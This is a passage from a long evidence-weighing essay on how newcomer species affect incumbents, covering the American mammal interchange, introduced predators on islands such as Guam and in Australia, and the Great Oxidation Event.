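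The size of the decline is uncertain too. About half of the sampled southern diversity in the late Miocene comes from a single rock formation in Argentina, where palaeontologists have searched for fossils for more than a century. The model corrects for differences in sampling between periods, but the decline may still look steeper than it was because its starting point depends so heavily on one exceptionally rich site.

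### Whether southern mammals were easier prey

Newcomers can harm incumbents by eating them as well as by competing with them. *The asymmetry in the Great American Biotic Interchange in mammals* (Faurby and Svenning, 2016) starts from the premise that South America had no effective mammalian predators before the interchange. If so, southern mammals would have been naive prey, like birds that evolved on islands without rats, and only the species that were hard to catch should have established themselves in North America.

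Faurby and Svenning tested this by comparing the traits of clades that did and did not colonise the other continent, allowing for how closely the clades were related. Southern clades did better in the north if they were large or lived in trees, both of which make an animal harder for mammalian predators to catch. The pattern appeared only when the analysis included recently extinct species, because most of the southern mammals that colonised North America died out at the end of the Pleistocene, probably from human hunting. The success of northern mammals moving south was not linked to predation risk.

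That last comparison is the most persuasive part. Size might have helped southern mammals only because large animals can travel farther, but then it should have helped northern mammals too. The premise is more doubtful. South America had its own predators, including sparassodonts that weighed as much as 150 kg and terror birds, which were large, flightless hunters. Faurby and Svenning's argument requires these to have been less dangerous than cats and dogs, which is hard to establish from bones.

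The predation account also helps explain which northern mammals succeeded. Carrillo and colleagues compared the number of newcomer genera in each order with the number expected if genera had crossed at random. In South America, the even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and camels, had 21 genera, compared with about 11 expected. The carnivorans (dogs, cats, bears and their relatives) had 21 instead of about 15. Northern rodents had only 12 instead of about 22, although poor sampling in the Andes may partly explain the shortfall. Deer and camels had evolved alongside carnivorans and were perhaps better at escaping them than South America's own hoofed mammals, which had not. But deer and camels could also have benefited from leaving their old diseases and parasites behind.

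Some lineages of southern plant-eaters lived alongside northern predators for more than two million years. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* (2026) lists *Toxodon*, *Macrauchenia*, *Glyptodon* and the giant sloth *Megatherium* among the South American animals that disappeared only about 12,000 years ago. *Toxodon* was a notoungulate and *Macrauchenia* a litoptern, two groups that had supposedly lost to the northerners. Researchers still disagree about how much people and the changing climate each contributed to these extinctions.

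### The sparassodonts

The sparassodonts, South America's native mammalian predators, were long considered the best example of southern inferiority. They included fox-like hunters and *Thylacosmilus*, which had sabre teeth like those of the northern cat *Smilodon*. Northern carnivorans now fill those niches, and older accounts held that they had outcompeted the sparassodonts.

The dates do not fit well with the idea that carnivorans outcompeted the sparassodonts. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, which found no sign of competition, puts the start of the decline at about 17 million years ago, when sparassodont species began to disappear faster than new ones arose. The first carnivorans, omnivorous relatives of the raccoon, arrived about ten million years later, and sparassodont extinction did not speed up. Dogs, cats and weasels, which would have been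 closer competitors, appear in the South American fossil record only after the last sparassodonts.

That gap is short. The youngest sparassodont fossils are about 3.04 million years old, and *Population Genetics of the Greater Grison* (2026) dates the first South American fossils of grisons, relatives of weasels, to between 3.0 and 2.5 million years ago. Fossils seldom include a group's first or last members, so the two groups could have overlapped. *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin but not vice versa*, in The Conversation, is therefore somewhat too confident in saying that the supposed competitors "probably never even met." But a late meeting cannot explain a decline that had been under way for more than ten million years.

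A comparison of sabre-toothed species gives modest support to the view that they did not compete. *No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the temperatures and rainfall at fossil sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the climate overlap between *Thylacosmilus* and *Smilodon populator*, the species widespread in South America, was only 0.10. The overlap with *Smilodon fatalis* was 0.34, but no fossils of that cat are known from Argentina, where *Thylacosmilus* lived. The main comparison uses only 28 fossil records, and two predators can live in similar climates without hunting the same prey.

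Falling numbers of prey, a cooling climate and the rise of the Andes are more likely causes of the sparassodonts' decline. When their prey groups became less diverse, sparassodonts produced fewer species or lost more of them. The sparassodonts and their prey could both have been responding to the loss of warm, wet forest. On present evidence, the northern carnivorans mostly took over niches that were already empty, as mammals had done after the dinosaurs died out.

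### Southern animals in the north

Opossums, porcupines and armadillos are the best-known southern mammals living in North America today, but they were once part of a larger group. In the early and middle Pleistocene, North America had about nine genera of southern sloths and anteaters, five of armadillos and their relatives, and four of southern rodents. One notoungulate, *Mixotoxodon*, also reached North America, as did a terror bird, *Titanis*, which hunted on a continent that had many wild cats and dogs.

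Counting only living animals understates how well South American animals did in North America. Their large species had been established there for a long time when people arrived, and the extinctions that followed disproportionately affected animals of southern origin. The present figure of 10% therefore reflects both the interchange and the effects of humans, who arrived much later.

North and South America each lost animals in the exchange but also gained some from the other. *Two major ecological shifts shaped 60 million years of ungulate faunal evolution* (2025) reports that large plant-eaters worldwide were losing variety in their ecological roles around 2.5 million years ago. In the Americas that variety recovered, apparently because of the new arrivals on each continent.

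### Whether other interchanges were as uneven

Lopsided exchanges are common. The Bering Strait between Alaska and Siberia opened about 3.5 million years ago, allowing cold-water species to move between the Pacific and the Atlantic through the Arctic. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij identified 295 species of shelled molluscs that took part or had ancestors that did (*Anatomy of an invasion*, first published in 1991). Of these, 261 came from the Pacific and 34 from the Arctic and Atlantic.

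The North Pacific has only 1.5 to 2.7 times as many mollusc species as the Arctic and Atlantic, so its larger species pool cannot explain the whole difference in the number of invaders. Vermeij found that regions with more earlier extinctions received more invaders. The northwestern Atlantic had probably lost the most species and received the most newcomers. The northeastern Atlantic came next, and the North Pacific had lost and received the fewest.

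In a broader comparison published in *Science* the same year, Vermeij proposed that prior extinction is the main reason exchanges are uneven. UC Davis' *How Humans Pave the Way for Plant and Animal Invasions* quotes him as saying that the presence of incumbents "evidently inhibits the establishment of invaders". South America fits this pattern, with heavy losses in the Pliocene followed by many newcomers in the Pleistocene, as we would expect if incumbents have an advantage. The correlation could also arise if the invaders caused the extinctions, but in the Atlantic, the communities that received the most Pacific species also seem to have been the most exposed to changes in climate.

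Superiority may still play a part. *The temperate marine Peruvian Province* (2024) notes that the North Pacific became a major source of colonists when its species grew larger in most ecological roles than those on other temperate coasts. Earlier, in the Miocene, the southern oceans had supplied successful colonists to the North Pacific, so any advantage one region had over another did not last. On land, *Asymmetric biotic interchange across the Bering land bridge between Eurasia and North America* likewise found that the balance of movement between the two continents varied over time.

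Biotic interchanges are more consistently asymmetric than fatal to the incumbents. Vermeij concluded that large marine invasions do not seem to threaten native species, and that some left a region with more species than it had before the extinctions that preceded the invasion. Hundreds of Red Sea species have entered the Mediterranean since the Suez Canal opened in 1869. Vermeij considered it plausible that invasions on land and in fresh water had killed off some native mammals and fish, so the American mammals belong to the group of cases more dangerous to incumbents.

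### Superior newcomers or weakened incumbents

The rates in the table do not show a general northern advantage. In the Pleistocene, southern newcomers to North America produced new genera about twice as fast as the northern incumbents and died out more slowly. If northern mammals were better wherever they lived, the southern newcomers should have done worse than the incumbents. Newcomers had higher origination rates than incumbents on both continents. The rates for southern newcomers are very uncertain because they are based on few genera.

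Newcomers probably did well partly because they were a selected group. Genera that could not cope with new habitats or unfamiliar predators never established themselves, so they do not appear among the newcomers, while the incumbents include weak genera as well as strong ones. An incumbent could therefore face a newcomer that was better than the average incumbent even if the newcomer's home continent had not produced better animals overall.

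The cause of the southern extinctions is unsettled because the main candidates overlap in time. The Pliocene interval covers 2.7 million years, during which the climate cooled, a meteorite struck and the first northern mammals spread. The role of climate is also unclear. Carrillo's team suspects the cooling and drying, while Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that South American mammals died out more in warm phases. Carrillo also mentions parasites and diseases carried by the newcomers, which would be very hard to detect in fossils.

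If a minority of the newcomers did much of the damage, they were most plausibly predators, and intelligence may have been part of their advantage. Søren Faurby, who worked on both the 2016 and the 2020 studies, suspects that carnivorans hunted better than the sparassodonts because they had more specialised teeth or larger brains (the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute's *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals when Americas collided evident today* (2020)). Extinction rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, and southern mammals could have been just as vulnerable to a less intelligent predator with the right teeth.

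## Introduced predators and island species without defences

We cannot tell from fossils whether northern predators killed off many of South America's mammals, but on islands biologists have watched predators arrive and counted the species that remained. Many of the victims were naive prey, meaning they lacked effective defences because their ancestors had never met that kind of predator.

### Three levels of naivety

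In 2007 the ecologists Peter Banks and Chris Dickman divided prey naivety into three levels. At the first, prey do not recognise the newcomer as a predator. At the second, they recognise it but respond wrongly, for instance by freezing when the predator hunts by smell. At the third, they respond correctly, but the newcomer is too fast or too skilful for the response to save them.

*Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* describes the first two levels of naïveté in a single food chain. Hard clams did not recognise the Asian shore crab, a recent arrival that eats them. The crab, in turn, recognised a native predator but had no effective response to it. When researchers tethered crabs in the field for 24 hours, predators ate all the Asian shore crabs but only one crab from each of two species with a longer history there. Newcomers can therefore be naive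 too, which may be one reason some invasions fail.

### How isolation removes defences

Defences against predators have drawbacks, since sharp senses use energy and frequent fleeing leaves less time to feed. Where there are no predators, individuals with weaker defences leave more offspring, so the defences fade over the generations. *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) reviews this process, which biologists call relaxed selection. One example is the kakapo of New Zealand, a flightless parrot that nests on the ground and gives away its position with its mating calls. It evolved without mammalian predators, and after people introduced some, its numbers fell to little more than a hundred.

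Prey can lose their defences quickly. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* cites a case in which prey lost the ability to recognise predators after 130 years of isolation. But some prey keep defences they have no current use for. On islands without mammalian predators, tammar wallabies still respond to mammalian predators if other kinds of predator are present, but have lost the response if there are no predators at all. Carthey and Blumstein suggest that defences against different predators are genetically linked, so a threat from one can preserve the defence against another.

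Some researchers dispute that naivety explains the damage. Wallach (2022) analysed studies of how warily small mammals respond to the scent of predators and concluded that the available research does not support the idea. Wooster (2024) challenges it for foxes in *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*. *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*, an analysis of 94 responses, found that Australian mammals consistently treat introduced foxes as a threat, possibly because they have lived with another canid, the dingo, for thousands of years. The mammals also showed some recognition of cats.

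These results are evidence mainly against the first level of naivety, and mainly in continental species. Researchers can test only surviving species, and the most naive may already have died out. An animal that is wary of a fox's scent may still be unable to escape the fox.

### Predators with other food

A predator that lives on a single prey species seldom drives it extinct, because predators starve or stop breeding as the prey become scarce, and the surviving prey then recover. If the predator has other food, its numbers stay high even as that prey becomes scarce.

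Suppose a bird population would grow by 20% a year without predators, but predators kill 30% of the birds each year. The population then shrinks by about 10% a year. If the predators can also eat plenty of rats and lizards, they keep searching the same ground and killing the same share of the birds, however few are left. A population of 1,000 would fall to one bird in about 66 years. If the predators ate only these birds, many would starve, and the bird population would start to recover once they killed less than 20% of it a year.

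In Australia, rabbits harm native mammals by feeding the cats and foxes that prey on them. Ecologists call this apparent competition, and it can occur whether or not the rabbits also eat the same plants as the native mammals. Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, describe foxes that broke into fenced reserves and killed 36–77% of the burrowing bettongs, small relatives of kangaroos, even when there were 700 rabbits for every bettong. In 1995 a virus escaped and killed most of the rabbits in many areas. Cats and foxes then declined, and several threatened desert mammals spread.

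### The brown tree snake on Guam

Guam is an island of 541 square kilometres in the western Pacific, more than 2,000 km from New Guinea, the Philippines and Japan. Its native vertebrates were mostly birds, bats and small lizards, whose ancestors had flown there or drifted there on vegetation. The brown tree snake arrived by accident around 1950, probably in military equipment that salvagers shipped from the New Guinea area after the Second World War. It climbs well, hunts at night and looks like a vine, so few people noticed it.

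*The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997) describes how birds then disappeared from the island. In the 1960s wildlife officials noticed that the southern third of Guam had no birds. By the end of the 1970s birds were missing from the southern two-thirds, and by 1985 most species were gone or survived only in small pockets at the northern tip. These birds had survived a wartime bombardment that flattened some of the forests, as well as regular typhoons.

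Officials suspected pesticides or a disease, and hired Julie Savidge to identify the disease. She found no sign of one and concluded in 1983 that the snake was responsible. Many ornithologists doubted that a snake could do so much damage. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge, 1987) then reported that snakes had attacked birds in baited traps very often where wild birds had declined, and rarely or never where wild birds were stable. Areas had also lost their birds in the same order that the snake reached them as it spread north. Introduced birds vanished along with native ones, while similar islands nearby without the snake kept their birds.

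The sheer number of snakes persuaded many of the doubters. At the peak Guam had about 100 per hectare, while large snakes elsewhere reach at most one to ten. Even on a generous estimate there had been only about 26 birds per hectare, so snakes would have outnumbered them by about four to one. Birds alone could not have fed so many snakes, but Guam had plenty of other prey. Rodda and colleagues removed an average of 55 rats per hectare from a patch of forest, whereas mainland tropical forests have between 1.5 and 19 rodents of all kinds per hectare.

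They also thought the prey's lack of history with such a predator was important. While Savidge was looking for the disease, she kept some bridled white-eyes, small birds that sleep side by side. One night a snake got into the aviary and ate three of the six birds on a branch. The other three stayed on the branch, next to the snake's head.

| Native group | Species before the snake | What happened to them |
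|---|---|---|
| Forest birds | 12 | Six lost from Guam, two extinct, two extinct in the wild, two still present |
| Lizards | 12 | Six lost from Guam, three rare, two less common, one as common as on nearby islands |
| Bats | 3 | Two lost, one declining |

The figures for birds come from Island Conservation's *New Tech for Island Restoration* and include two subspecies, one extinct and the other extinct in the wild. The figures for lizards and bats come from Rodda and colleagues, who consider the snake the likely cause of several lizard losses but note that other introduced animals make the cause harder to establish. They had no population data to explain the loss of the two bats. By 1990 most of Guam's forest contained only three native vertebrate species, all small lizards, according to *The role of introduced species in the degradation of island ecosystems* (1998).

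The evidence is strong for the birds. It also shows that a newcomer's record at home can be a poor guide to its effects in a new place, because snakes rarely reduce the populations of their prey elsewhere. The brown tree snake does not breed quickly, usually laying three or four eggs at a time, and it took decades to spread across the island.

### Counting losses across many islands

Guam could be an exception, so larger datasets matter. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues compared 220 islands in *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (2004). A native bird species was more likely to have disappeared from an island where more species of predatory mammal had become established since European colonisation. The effect was stronger for birds found nowhere else.

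Islands with more introduced mammals probably also had more ships, settlers and farms, so some of this correlation may be due to people. Blackburn and colleagues found no such relationship for the share of surviving birds that are now threatened. They attribute this to what ecologists call an extinction filter, meaning that the most vulnerable species had already died out. An island can therefore have few threatened birds because it has already lost its most vulnerable ones.

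A team led by Tim Doherty of Deakin University extended the count to the whole world in 2016. They combined the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List of threatened species with about 1,000 other references, according to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*. *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, an article by team members in The Conversation, reports that 30 species of introduced mammal contributed to the extinction of 87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles, or 58% of recent extinctions in those groups. Rodents were involved in 75 extinctions and cats in 63, with some extinctions counted under both.

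The broadest assessment of invasive species is by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), through which governments commission scientific reviews. It covers plants, microbes and invertebrates as well as vertebrates. The assessment took 86 researchers four and a half years and drew on 13,000 references, according to Carbon Brief's *Major global report reveals how climate, land use and trade drive invasive*. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) report in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16%.

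Most of these extinctions also had other causes, such as hunting or habitat loss, and the incumbent might have survived the newcomer alone. The 16% is therefore the safer figure for claims about what newcomers do by themselves, though even that depends on how reliably researchers can assign causes.

Most newcomers do far less harm. People have established more than 37,000 species outside their natural ranges, and researchers have documented damage to nature from about 3,500 of them. Only 218 are known to have eliminated a native species from an area, although nobody has studied most of the rest closely.

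### The dispute over Australia's cats and foxes

At least 40 Australian mammal species have died out since European settlement began in 1788, more than a third of all modern mammal extinctions. Most conservation biologists blame cats, which also arrived in 1788, and foxes, which arrived in the 1870s. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, argue that this view rests largely on expert opinion. They say the same of Doherty's study, which they found had no evidence for 46 of the 54 extinctions it attributed to cats.

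Wallach and Lundgren compared the date of each lost population's last record with the date when the predator reached the area. They could not confirm that the predator had come first for 43.6% of the losses attributed to foxes and 19.6% of those attributed to cats. They also pooled 45 datasets on abundance and found that threatened mammals were scarcer where there were more foxes, but found no such relationship with cats.

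Woinarski and colleagues reanalysed the dates. The last record of a species came on average 41 years after cats arrived and four years after foxes did. The last record preceded the arrival of cats in only two of the usable cases, both undated bones to which Wallach and Lundgren had given dates of 1788 and 1789. The last record is also a poor guide to when a species went extinct in a desert that collectors seldom visited. Aboriginal people often remembered seeing animals long after the last museum specimen was collected.

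Threatened Australian mammals usually flourish when biologists release them on islands or in fenced reserves free of cats and foxes, while releases into similar land where the predators remain mostly fail. This is better evidence than timing that the predators caused the mammals' decline. Cats have been in Australia since about 1788, so almost any later decline would have followed their arrival, whatever its cause. Four pairs of related species provide further evidence. All eight species disappeared from the mainland, but one in each pair also lived on islands that cats and foxes had not reached, and only those four survive.

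This makes it very likely that cats and foxes caused many of the losses. Wallach and Lundgren are still right that the evidence for many individual species is thin. Nine of the 40 extinctions clearly had other causes, including hunting and rising seas, so a total based on expert judgement could be wrong in some details even if cats and foxes were the main causes.

### Why competitors cause fewer extinctions

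In a 2003 review, Mark Davis found that introduced predators and diseases had caused many extinctions, but that biologists could attribute very few to competition from introduced species. In 2008, Dov Sax and Steven Gaines found a similar contrast on islands. Oceanic islands now have about as many foreign plant species growing wild as native ones, but few native plants have died out as a result. In New Zealand, roughly 2,000 foreign plant species grow wild alongside about 2,000 native ones, and only three native species are known to have died out.

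Competition does a lot of damage short of extinction. In the IPBES assessment, it accounts for 24% of the documented ways in which invasive species harm native ones, while predation accounts for 18%. But predation is more likely to end in extinction. A competitor harms an incumbent only to the extent that their niches overlap, so a native plant that loses the good soil can often survive in the poor soil. A predator can harm prey whose diet doesn't overlap with its own, and it can kill healthy adults that would have survived a food shortage.

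The low count may be misleading, however, because extinction through competition can be slow. If an invading grass smothers every seedling of a tree species that lives for 300 years, some of the trees will still be standing two centuries later, although none can be replaced. Ecologists call these delayed extinctions an extinction debt. Davis thought that competition might take longer than predation to cause extinctions, and Sax and Gaines also left this possibility open. In 2013 Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine modelled native plants in a Californian landscape that European grasses had invaded. The natives survived in scattered patches that were becoming smaller and harder for seeds to reach, and they found that some species could take hundreds of years to disappear.

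So a few centuries of coexistence do not show that an incumbent is safe. But extinction debt could be used to explain any lack of extinctions, so the argument needs evidence that particular species are failing to replace themselves. For now, the record supports the narrower conclusion that competitors drive species extinct much more slowly than predators do. The slow decline of the conifers fits this conclusion.

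### Islands and continents

Islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but have had 75% of the known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. That is more than fifty times as many extinctions per square kilometre as on continents. New Zealand has lost 40–50% of its native bird species since people arrived, and *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* cites an estimate that introduced mammals contributed to more than half of those losses.

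Naivety explains only part of this. A species that lives on one small island becomes extinct if a predator eliminates it there, while a continental species can lose a whole region and survive elsewhere. Comparing local extinctions instead of global ones partly removes this effect. Local extinctions make up 9% of the documented impacts of invasive species on islands and 4% on mainlands. These figures are shares of reports, not the risk in each encounter, but they suggest that much of the fiftyfold gap comes from the small ranges of island species.

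An island's size and climate also matter. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, which modelled losses from islands worldwide, found that removing invasive mammals could halve the risk to highly threatened birds and mammals on small, dry islands but might do little on large, wet ones.

Some continental waters resemble islands. Cichlid fish in Lake Victoria had lived for thousands of years without large predatory fish. After people introduced the Nile perch in the 1950s, about 40% of the lake's native cichlid species disappeared within two decades. Biologists often attribute such losses to the prey's naivety about new predators, although few have tested the idea.

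### Prey that acquired defences in time

Prey can sometimes develop defences against a new predator, given enough time. On the Australian mainland, where bandicoots (rabbit-sized marsupials) have lived with dingoes for thousands of years, they avoid gardens with dogs. In Tasmania, which never had dingoes, they visit gardens with dogs or cats as readily as any others, even though more than 25 residents reported that their pets had killed bandicoots. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* concludes that 200 years of exposure was too short for the Tasmanian animals to learn or evolve the right response.

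Experience with one predator can also prepare prey for another. On one Pacific island, skinks avoided newly arrived black rats, perhaps because they had lived with a smaller species of rat for about 3,000 years. Prey with a dormant defence can adapt much faster. When wolves returned to Yellowstone National Park in the United States, elk regained their wariness within one generation. Moseby (2015) distinguishes between naivety that comes from a species' evolutionary history and naivety in captive-bred animals that have never met a predator. Training can help with the second kind. In one trial, bilbies, another Australian marsupial, were more likely to survive after release if they had lived alongside predators.

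*When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* correctly argues that no predator can stay unfamiliar forever, because prey that do not die out must adapt. But a particular species may die out first. Bettongs disappeared from each district of New South Wales within five years of the fox's arrival there. Tasmania's bandicoots have so far survived without learning to avoid cats or dogs, so naive prey do not always die out. Prey may have enough generations to adapt if the predator is slower or scarcer.

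### Testing the claim that only humans exterminate

Several island extinctions refute the claim by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues that no non-human species is known to have exterminated another. Roy and colleagues name the black rat as the only cause of the extinction of two rice rat species in the Galápagos, and the brown tree snake as the cause of the Guam flycatcher's extinction. Woinarski and colleagues attribute the loss of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat that disappeared after 2000, to an introduced wolf snake.

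People carried all of these newcomers and, by definition, every invasive species in the IPBES figures. They also often cleared the land or supplied extra prey, such as rabbits. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often species exterminate one another without human help, since a snake might not have crossed 2,000 km of ocean in a million years. They are better evidence of what can happen once a newcomer meets a native species, because the snakes hunted the birds without human direction. In the second species argument people also introduce the newcomer, so their role here doesn't invalidate the comparison.

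Invaders were often dangerous for reasons other than intelligence. The brown tree snake hunts by both sight and smell, but it also swallows paper towels and attacks animals far too large to eat, including sleeping babies. Its victims on Guam included fruit bats and probably the Mariana crow, a member of a bird family known for solving problems. Only five crows remained on the island by 1996. The black rats of the Galápagos had no obvious mental advantage over the rice rats they replaced. Cats and foxes may well have been cleverer than some of the animals they killed, but they also had speed and sharp teeth, and their prey were often slow to flee.

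## The Great Oxidation Event and incumbents undone by a changed environment

The brown tree snake killed Guam's birds directly, but a newcomer can also eliminate incumbents it never meets, by releasing waste or altering its surroundings until they can no longer live there. The largest known change of this kind is the Great Oxidation Event, which began about 2.4 billion years ago. Oxygen from photosynthesis started to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none, and it was poisonous to much of the life of the time.

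In the Lotka–Volterra equations, harmful waste raises α₁₂, the harm each newcomer does to the incumbent, even if the two eat different food. The incumbent may have no effect on the newcomer, so α₂₁ can be zero, in which case the incumbent can't keep the newcomer out. Becoming scarce can save prey from a predator that eats nothing else, but it doesn't save the incumbent here, because the newcomer loses nothing when the incumbent dies off. The newcomer produces less waste only if it runs short of something it needs or if the waste harms it too.

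### From photosynthesis to oxygen in the air

All life at the time was microbial. The earliest photosynthetic microbes took the electrons they needed from substances such as hydrogen and dissolved iron, whose supply limited their growth. Cyanobacteria evolved a way to take electrons from water:

CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

CH₂O stands for the organic matter the cell builds, and oxygen is the by-product. Water was available almost everywhere. According to *Bioavailable phosphite in the surface ocean during the Great Oxidation Event*, life's production of organic matter may have risen about tenfold as the new process spread.

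Oxygen may have collected in parts of the surface ocean by about three billion years ago, several hundred million years before it stayed in the air (Lyons, Tino and colleagues, 2024, *Co‐evolution of early Earth environments and microbial life*). Chemical sinks, substances that react with oxygen and remove it, caused the delay. They included hydrogen and methane in the atmosphere, iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes. If cyanobacteria released 100 units of oxygen a year and the sinks could absorb 120, almost none would accumulate. If the sinks could later absorb only 95, five units a year would be left over, even with no increase in production.

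Lyons and colleagues think that weakening oxygen sinks may have mattered more than rising oxygen production. Hydrogen was escaping to space, and the supply of reactive material from the Earth's interior was changing. *Oxidative metabolisms catalyzed Earth's oxygenation* raises the possibility that the atmosphere had two stable states, one poor in oxygen and one rich in it, and that feedbacks pushed it from one to the other. In either case, an observer measuring the air would have found little lasting change for hundreds of millions of years, and the newcomers' past harmlessness was a poor guide to what their waste would do later.

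### The sulphur isotope evidence

The best evidence for the date of the Great Oxidation Event comes from sulphur isotopes, forms of the element whose atoms differ slightly in mass. Most processes sort these isotopes by mass, so a shift in sulphur-34 comes with a shift about half as large in sulphur-33. Many rocks from before the event don't show this ratio. In the laboratory, ultraviolet light can produce a similar departure from it by splitting sulphur dioxide, a gas that volcanoes emit.

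Oxygen would remove the sulphur isotope pattern in two ways. It forms ozone, which shields sulphur dioxide from ultraviolet light. Even at 0.001% of today's level, oxygen would also convert nearly all the sulphur dioxide to sulphate, remixing the separated isotopes before they reached the seabed. *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth* (Kasting and Ji, 2025) describes the pattern as strong between 2.7 and 2.5 billion years ago and almost absent after about 2.3 billion.

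Some details are still unsettled. Models of the ancient atmosphere have not reproduced the size of the sulphur isotope pattern. *Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event* reports that the pattern kept disappearing and returning in Western Australia until after 2.31 billion years ago, possibly because old rocks eroded and passed their sulphur to new ones. But when Uveges, Izon and colleagues (2023) corrected for where and when geologists had collected samples, in *Reconciling discrepant minor sulfur isotope records of the Great Oxidation Event*, they could barely detect this recycling worldwide.

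The sulphur evidence is therefore good evidence that oxygen rose above a trace, but it does not show that oxygen reached a level that would kill many microbes. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* dates the first crossing of the threshold to about 2.43 billion years ago and puts the later peak at 1–40% of today's level.

### Why oxygen harms unprotected cells

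Oxygen strongly attracts electrons. Inside a cell it can turn into even more reactive substances, such as superoxide and hydrogen peroxide, which damage proteins and DNA by removing electrons and breaking chemical bonds. Organisms that live with oxygen make enzymes that neutralise these substances, and they can repair some of the damage. Anaerobes, microbes that live without oxygen, often have weaker defences, and oxygen kills many of them or stops them from growing.

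Oxygen also disables some enzymes, including nitrogenase, which converts nitrogen gas into a form that cells can use. Kasting and Ji point out that this is a problem for cyanobacteria too. These newcomers had to protect themselves from the oxygen they produced as waste.

### Testing the oxygen catastrophe

Popular accounts often say that this waste oxygen killed most life on Earth. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen*, a 2022 paper, calls the resulting extinction "one of the most disastrous biological events that our planet has ever known". It describes oxygen rising to about 150 mmHg, close to today's roughly 160. That is well above the range of 1–40% of today's level, within which Kasting and Ji consider about 10% likely.

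Nobody can check the claim against a count of lost species, because microbes rarely leave identifiable fossils and lineages that died out completely do not appear in family trees built from the DNA of living organisms. The share of species that oxygen eliminated could have been tiny or enormous.

The DNA of living bacteria does show what happened to the lineages that survived. In *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025) inferred which ancestral bacteria could live with oxygen. They explained the method in an earlier version, *An evolutionary timescale for Bacteria calibrated using the Great Oxidation Event* (2023). They built a tree from 1,007 genomes and trained a program on living species whose response to oxygen was known from experiments. The program predicted whether a species could grow in oxygen from its genes alone,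 and was right more than 95% of the time. They then reconstructed the genes of each ancestor on the tree and ran the program on them.

Most of the major groups of bacteria began as anaerobes, and most switches to living with oxygen came after the Great Oxidation Event. Bacteria can acquire genes from unrelated species, and over hundreds of millions of years many incumbents adapted using oxygen-related genes that had spread from the lineage of the newcomers, the cyanobacteria. One group of oxygen-using bacteria later gave rise to mitochondria.

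The late date for most switches rests partly on an assumption, because the dating method treated oxygen-tolerant lineages as more likely to be younger than the event. But Davín and colleagues found that the resulting dates also fit the history of gene transfers better. Gene transfers offer a separate way to compare timescales, since two lineages can exchange genes only if they live at the same time.

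The exceptions are more convincing because they appeared despite the assumption. The earliest switch to using oxygen was in an ancestor of cyanobacteria around 3.2 billion years ago, according to Astrobiology's *Machine learning helps construct an evolutionary timeline of bacteria* (2025). Some microbes may therefore have used small amounts of oxygen before photosynthesis produced it. However, *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* places the origin of key oxygen-using enzymes after the event.

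Patches of water rich in cyanobacteria, which Kasting and Ji call oxygen oases, would have given other microbes some early exposure to oxygen. An older estimate put the oxygen in them at about 8% of today's level, and later models put it at roughly 0.4–4%. Oxygen that escaped into the air drifted downwind and lasted only a few hours. Microbes living near an oasis could have evolved defences hundreds of millions of years before the whole atmosphere changed, while Guam's birds had only a few decades to adapt to the snake.

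So the idea of a general massacre has little support, although heavy losses among the unprotected remain possible.

### Ice and a collapse in productivity

The newcomers may have done more damage by changing the climate. The Sun was about a fifth dimmer than today, so the Earth needed a stronger greenhouse effect to stay warm, and methane may have supplied part of it. In 2005 Robert Kopp and colleagues proposed that, perhaps within a million years, oxygen from newly evolved cyanobacteria had destroyed the methane and caused a Snowball Earth, a freeze in which ice reaches close to the equator.

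Severe glaciations did occur between about 2.45 and 2.2 billion years ago. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* cites recent work suggesting that oxygen first rose before the ice formed, as this explanation requires. The amount of methane is less certain. Studies by Kasting's group put it at 100–1,000 parts per million, enough to warm the Earth by 6–12°C, while other researchers estimate 1–50 parts per million once photosynthesis was producing oxygen. If the lower figures are right, there was too little methane for its loss to have caused the glaciations.

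*Extreme sensitivity in Snowball Earth formation to mountains on PaleoProterozoic supercontinents* mentions another possible cause of the ice, the weathering of fresh volcanic rock exposed as a continent broke up, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. The ice may in turn have helped to raise oxygen. In a model by Harada, Miura and colleagues (2025), described in *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans*, the thaw after a Snowball Earth leads to extensive oxidation over the following one to ten million years. A small rise in oxygen could therefore have started the freeze, and a larger rise could have followed it. Kopp's account of the cause is still plausible, but evidence that cyanobacteria produced oxygen long before the ice counts against the idea that they had only just evolved.

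The amount of living matter on Earth seems to have dropped enormously at the end of the Great Oxidation Event, about 2.05 billion years ago, according to Stanford's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction*. Malcolm Hodgskiss, Peter Crockford and colleagues inferred the drop from isotopes in barite, a mineral that can preserve a chemical record of the ancient atmosphere, from islands in Canada's Hudson Bay. The title's comparison with the dinosaur extinction is misleading, because that extinction is measured by the share of species lost, while the barite is evidence of how much living matter the world produced. Productivity can collapse with few species dying out.

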